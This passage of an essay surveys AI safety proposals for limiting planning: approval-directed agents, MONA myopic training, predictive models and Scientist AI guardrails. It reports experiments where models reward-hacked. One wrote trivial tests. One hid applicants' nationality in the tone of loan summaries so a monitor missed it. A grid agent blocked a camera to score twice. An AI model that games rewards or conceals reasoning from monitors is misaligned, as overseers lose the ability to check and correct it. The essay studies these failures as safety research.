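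Yudkowsky has worried that their disagreement may not be testable before mistakes become critical. Leela is a small early test of one part of it. The network was trained to predict the results of a tree search and developed look-ahead that nobody had designed, much as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. Leela doesn't test whether such look-ahead would turn against an overseer, because a chess network has no overseer to deceive.

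### An analogy with the chess transformer

The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues can serve as an analogy for training on approval:

| Chess | Approval |
|---|---|
| Stockfish scores a move | The overseer rates an action |
| The network learns to predict the score | The agent learns to predict the rating |
| A few lines of code play the move with the highest predicted score | The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating |
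| Training treats each move separately | Training treats each action separately |

The training loss for each move does not depend on how the game continued, so in this sense the training is completely short-sighted. The resulting program still sacrifices pieces for advantages that arrive several moves later, because Stockfish looked ahead to produce the scores used in training.

An overseer who thinks carefully about the future could train foresight into an agent in the same way. The agent might learn to look ahead internally if that is a good way to predict the overseer's ratings. Giving feedback on single actions therefore doesn't ensure that the agent won't consider later ones.

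The analogy is imperfect. Researchers found representations of future moves in Leela, not in this transformer, which may predict many scores by recognising patterns. The transformer also can't influence Stockfish, whereas an agent may be able to flatter or mislead a person.

A defender of approval-directed agents could reply that the design is meant to include this kind of foresight, and that the danger of internal planning depends on whose goal it serves. An overseer who asks for a bridge will want the agent to consider how the bridge will hold up in twenty years. The design rules out an agent pursuing outcomes of its own, and an agent that looks twenty years ahead to work out what the overseer would approve of isn't doing that.

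This is a good reply, but it leaves open the difficult question of whether the trained network, if it plans, does so to do what Hugh would approve of on reflection or to get a high recorded rating. These aims lead to the same behaviour wherever Hugh rates correctly. Christiano argues that an agent whose internal steps also needed approval would not look for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh wouldn't approve of looking for them. Ordinary training on ratings doesn't require approval of the internal steps. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with their graders, which suggests that training can strengthen the aim of getting high ratings.

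Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent should be half-hearted rather than work against the overseer. This seems plausible for mistakes in the ratings. Approval-direction offers less protection against an internal planner with a different aim, because the planner could earn good ratings until doing so no longer served that aim.

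### Myopic training and MONA

The most developed experiments on short-sighted training come from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several steps that only work together and that its designers wouldn't want. The two kinds of training favour actions at step 1 that maximise different sums:

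ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + a₁

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The term a₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered, and had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose the model's code would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and 100% of a trivial set. Under ordinary training, the thorough set earns 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial set earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the model is rewarded for writing trivial tests. Under MONA, the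 test-writing step earns 0.1 with either set, so the model has no incentive to prefer the trivial one.

The experiment's results matched what this calculation suggests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its code did badly on good held-out tests. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on the held-out tests.

In another experiment, the model first summarised a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. After ordinary training, the model made nearly perfect decisions, although a monitor that read the full summaries found almost no mention of nationality.

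The model had hidden the nationality in the summary's tone. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary presented the narrow margin as a sign of low debt. After the team changed only her nationality to English, the summary described how little money she had left as a concern. The MONA model stayed at about 70%, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

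In a simple grid game that allowed longer sequences, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would detect the box and end the game. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward. With a horizon of one step, it did the intended task. With noisier approval ratings, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some settings it could still do so without cheating.

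### What short-sighted training leaves open

MONA limits what training rewards but does not limit how far the network can look ahead. Each step in the programming experiment is a whole response of up to 4,096 tokens, so a plan like Claude's choice of a rhyme about seven words in advance fits within one step. In a post about the MONA paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent can plan without any long-term reward because it has learned from text written by people who plan.

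Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA objective gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still leaves an incentive to influence the current rating, for example by persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well. The post also warns that there are no guarantees, because an agent with its own goal could use a single step to commit its future selves to that goal, even though training never rewarded this. The post traces much of this concern to AI researcher Richard Ngo's criticism of myopic training.

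Part of Ngo's criticism is mathematical. Anyone who has a rating for every action can convert the ratings into ordinary rewards:

reward = rating of this action − γ × highest rating available at the next step

With γ = 1, an action rated 60 that leads to a situation where the best action is rated 55 gets a reward of 60 − 55 = 5. A far-sighted agent trained on these rewards has the same best behaviour as a short-sighted agent trained on the ratings. Both have to work out which actions will rate highly, and planning helps with that. A short horizon in training therefore gives no strong reason to expect short-sighted thinking.

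The reply is that the foresight comes from the overseer, which is safer. If an overseer approves only of actions whose point they understand, training reinforces only plans that make sense to them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but because the ratings now depended on outcomes, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

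The chess analogy fails here because Stockfish scores a move by simulating what follows, which is closer to the approval that failed in the loan task than to a person's prediction. This is harmless in chess because the simulation uses the real rules and winning is exactly what the players want.

Ngo also doubts that an overseer can judge long plans without being exposed to their contents. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to spread propaganda through it. An overseer who judges the first paragraph by accurately predicting the rest may be swayed by the predicted propaganda. A vaguer prediction would avoid this but would also make a good plot harder to recognise.

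Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may make agents less capable. They give the example of "Move 37" from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. No human overseer would have rated it highly in advance, so MONA would probably not have taught it. This loss would come from the overseer's ratings, not the short horizon. They prove that an agent that looks only at the current step will play perfectly if the ratings equal the future reward under perfect play. For current systems, they recommend better monitoring instead of MONA.

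A follow-up shows how much depends on the ratings. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid game and replaced the perfect overseer with small trained classifiers. The first two rows come from the original team's data:

| Training | Cheated | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect ratings | 0% | 99.9% |
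| MONA with learned ratings, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. It is also weak evidence against learned ratings, because that run lasted only 1,536 training steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. Heath notes that longer training might restore either the agent's ability or its cheating.

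### Predictors and imitators

Another approach is to build a system that only predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, given the text so far. A user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report the researcher writes a year later. The system's task is to predict that report, regardless of what the report leads to.

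Hubinger and colleagues want the predictor to be myopic, meaning that it makes each output as accurate as possible and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Such a system wouldn't try to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

A model can look ahead internally while choosing each word only to predict that word well. Poets choose words to set up a rhyme, so a model that predicts a poem well needs some idea of the rhyme before it appears. Claude could write "like" because "rabbit" is coming and still be making the best prediction of each word. In the first stage of training, choosing words to make the rest of the text easier to predict wouldn't work, since the next words come from an existing document whatever the model predicts. In later training on the model's own outputs, its choices do affect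 the words that follow, so this strategy can work. The poem experiments can't show whether Claude was only predicting each word or also choosing words to make later ones easier, because it had gone through both kinds of training.

Evidence from Leela suggests that learning to predict a planner often leads to something similar to planning. But a predictor doesn't have to repeat all of the planner's work, because many of the planner's choices follow regular patterns. Look-ahead is probably most useful where the choice depends on details that no familiar pattern covers. Those are also the cases in which people would most like help from a predictor of experts.

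If the predictor does contain plans, their danger depends on whose plans they are. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a model will predict the output of another AI system without the user realising it. If a user asks for a brilliant paper from the distant future, the model might predict what an AI would write, and a good prediction would include any deception that AI would attempt. They propose giving the model context that makes a trustworthy human author more likely.

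It is also uncertain whether a given language model is a pure predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that tries to maximise its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Evidence that a model planned a word in advance does little to show which of these it is, because a pure predictor of human writing would plan words too.

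A safe predictor can also become part of an unsafe system. If a program always picks the action that the model predicts will lead to the happiest people on camera, it may pick one that only makes them look happy. The chess transformer is already used in a program that picks actions based on the model's predictions.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) think that imitating people is itself risky, because people deceive others and try to preserve themselves. Their proposed Scientist AI would explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. One part would generate theories that explain the observed data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals in the world and take no actions of its own.

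One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail around an AI agent. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and a fixed rule blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit, such as 1%. The guardrail has to look ahead to make these estimates, but it only vetoes actions and doesn't search for ones that bring about a preferred future.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI can model agents without being an agent itself. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela represents a winning line but doesn't play it, which supports this distinction. A Scientist AI that predicted a fraudster's next ten steps would contain a plan for fraud while working as intended.

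The remaining danger is that predictions can affect outcomes. A published election forecast can change how people vote, so more than one forecast might come true if published. A system that learned to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts would be influencing the world through its answers. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. They would also keep the training objective independent of interactions with the real world, and choose an objective with only one best solution, so that the system can't choose between equally good answers.

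Their proposal also avoids a persistent internal memory. This would prevent a system from extending a plan over many moves, as the Sokoban agent does. It wouldn't prevent look-ahead within a single pass, since Leela computes its later moves from scratch in every position.

Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make a Scientist AI safer, because training should come closer to the single best solution. That argument concerns the system's answers, but two networks could work differently yet give nearly the same answers in training, then answer unusual questions differently. The argument therefore depends on how closely real training approaches the ideal solution, including on questions nobody thought to test.

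### Whether anyone could certify that a network doesn't plan

A developer who relies on a network not planning would have to show that it doesn't plan, which is much harder than finding an example of planning. Every successful experiment began with a guess about what the plan might be and where the network might store it, so a failed test may mean only that the guess was wrong. This may be why Anthropic's method found no planned word in some poems.

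Repeating a test helps little if it fails for the same reason each time. If a method had an independent 50% chance of detecting a plan in each poem, it would miss the plans in five poems in a row only about 3% of the time. But if it misses them because the model keeps its plans somewhere the method doesn't look, it will miss them in the next thousand poems too. A probe may also detect a plan that the network never uses, and backup components can hide one that it does use. Behaviour doesn't settle whether a network plans either, as the forgotten puzzles show.

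A limit on the network's depth offers firmer assurance, because it applies regardless of what the network has learned. But it rules out only long chains of dependent steps, and the construction by Ma and Sojoudi shows that even a shallow network can look far ahead on some problems. A depth limit also doesn't rule out a mesa-controller, which needs no search.

If models kept long reasoning in writing, people could read the plans that are too long for a single pass, such as the star-graph models' longest paths. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that people who rely on written reasoning still have to trust the computation that produces each word. That trust can fail, as in the loan experiment, where the monitor read everything the model wrote but missed the nationality hidden in the tone.

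In one run of that experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality. The model hid it anyway, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Removing the pressure to fool a monitor may therefore not be enough to keep written reasoning transparent.

It may be more useful to certify what goal a system's planning serves. An experimenter could leave the available actions unchanged, alter only what the overseer would approve of, and check whether the plan changes to match. Højmark and colleagues did something similar with beliefs about graders, though they measured behaviour rather than plans. The test would also need cases where the overseer's recorded rating differs from their considered judgement. Otherwise, an agent that wants high ratings and an agent that does what the overseer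 really wants would both pass.

Removing planning altogether would substantially hurt performance. Leela plays far worse without its last few layers, where look-ahead starts to affect the move scores, although those layers also do other useful work. Language models use look-ahead in ordinary writing, since even the choice between "a" and "an" can depend on a noun that the model hasn't written yet.
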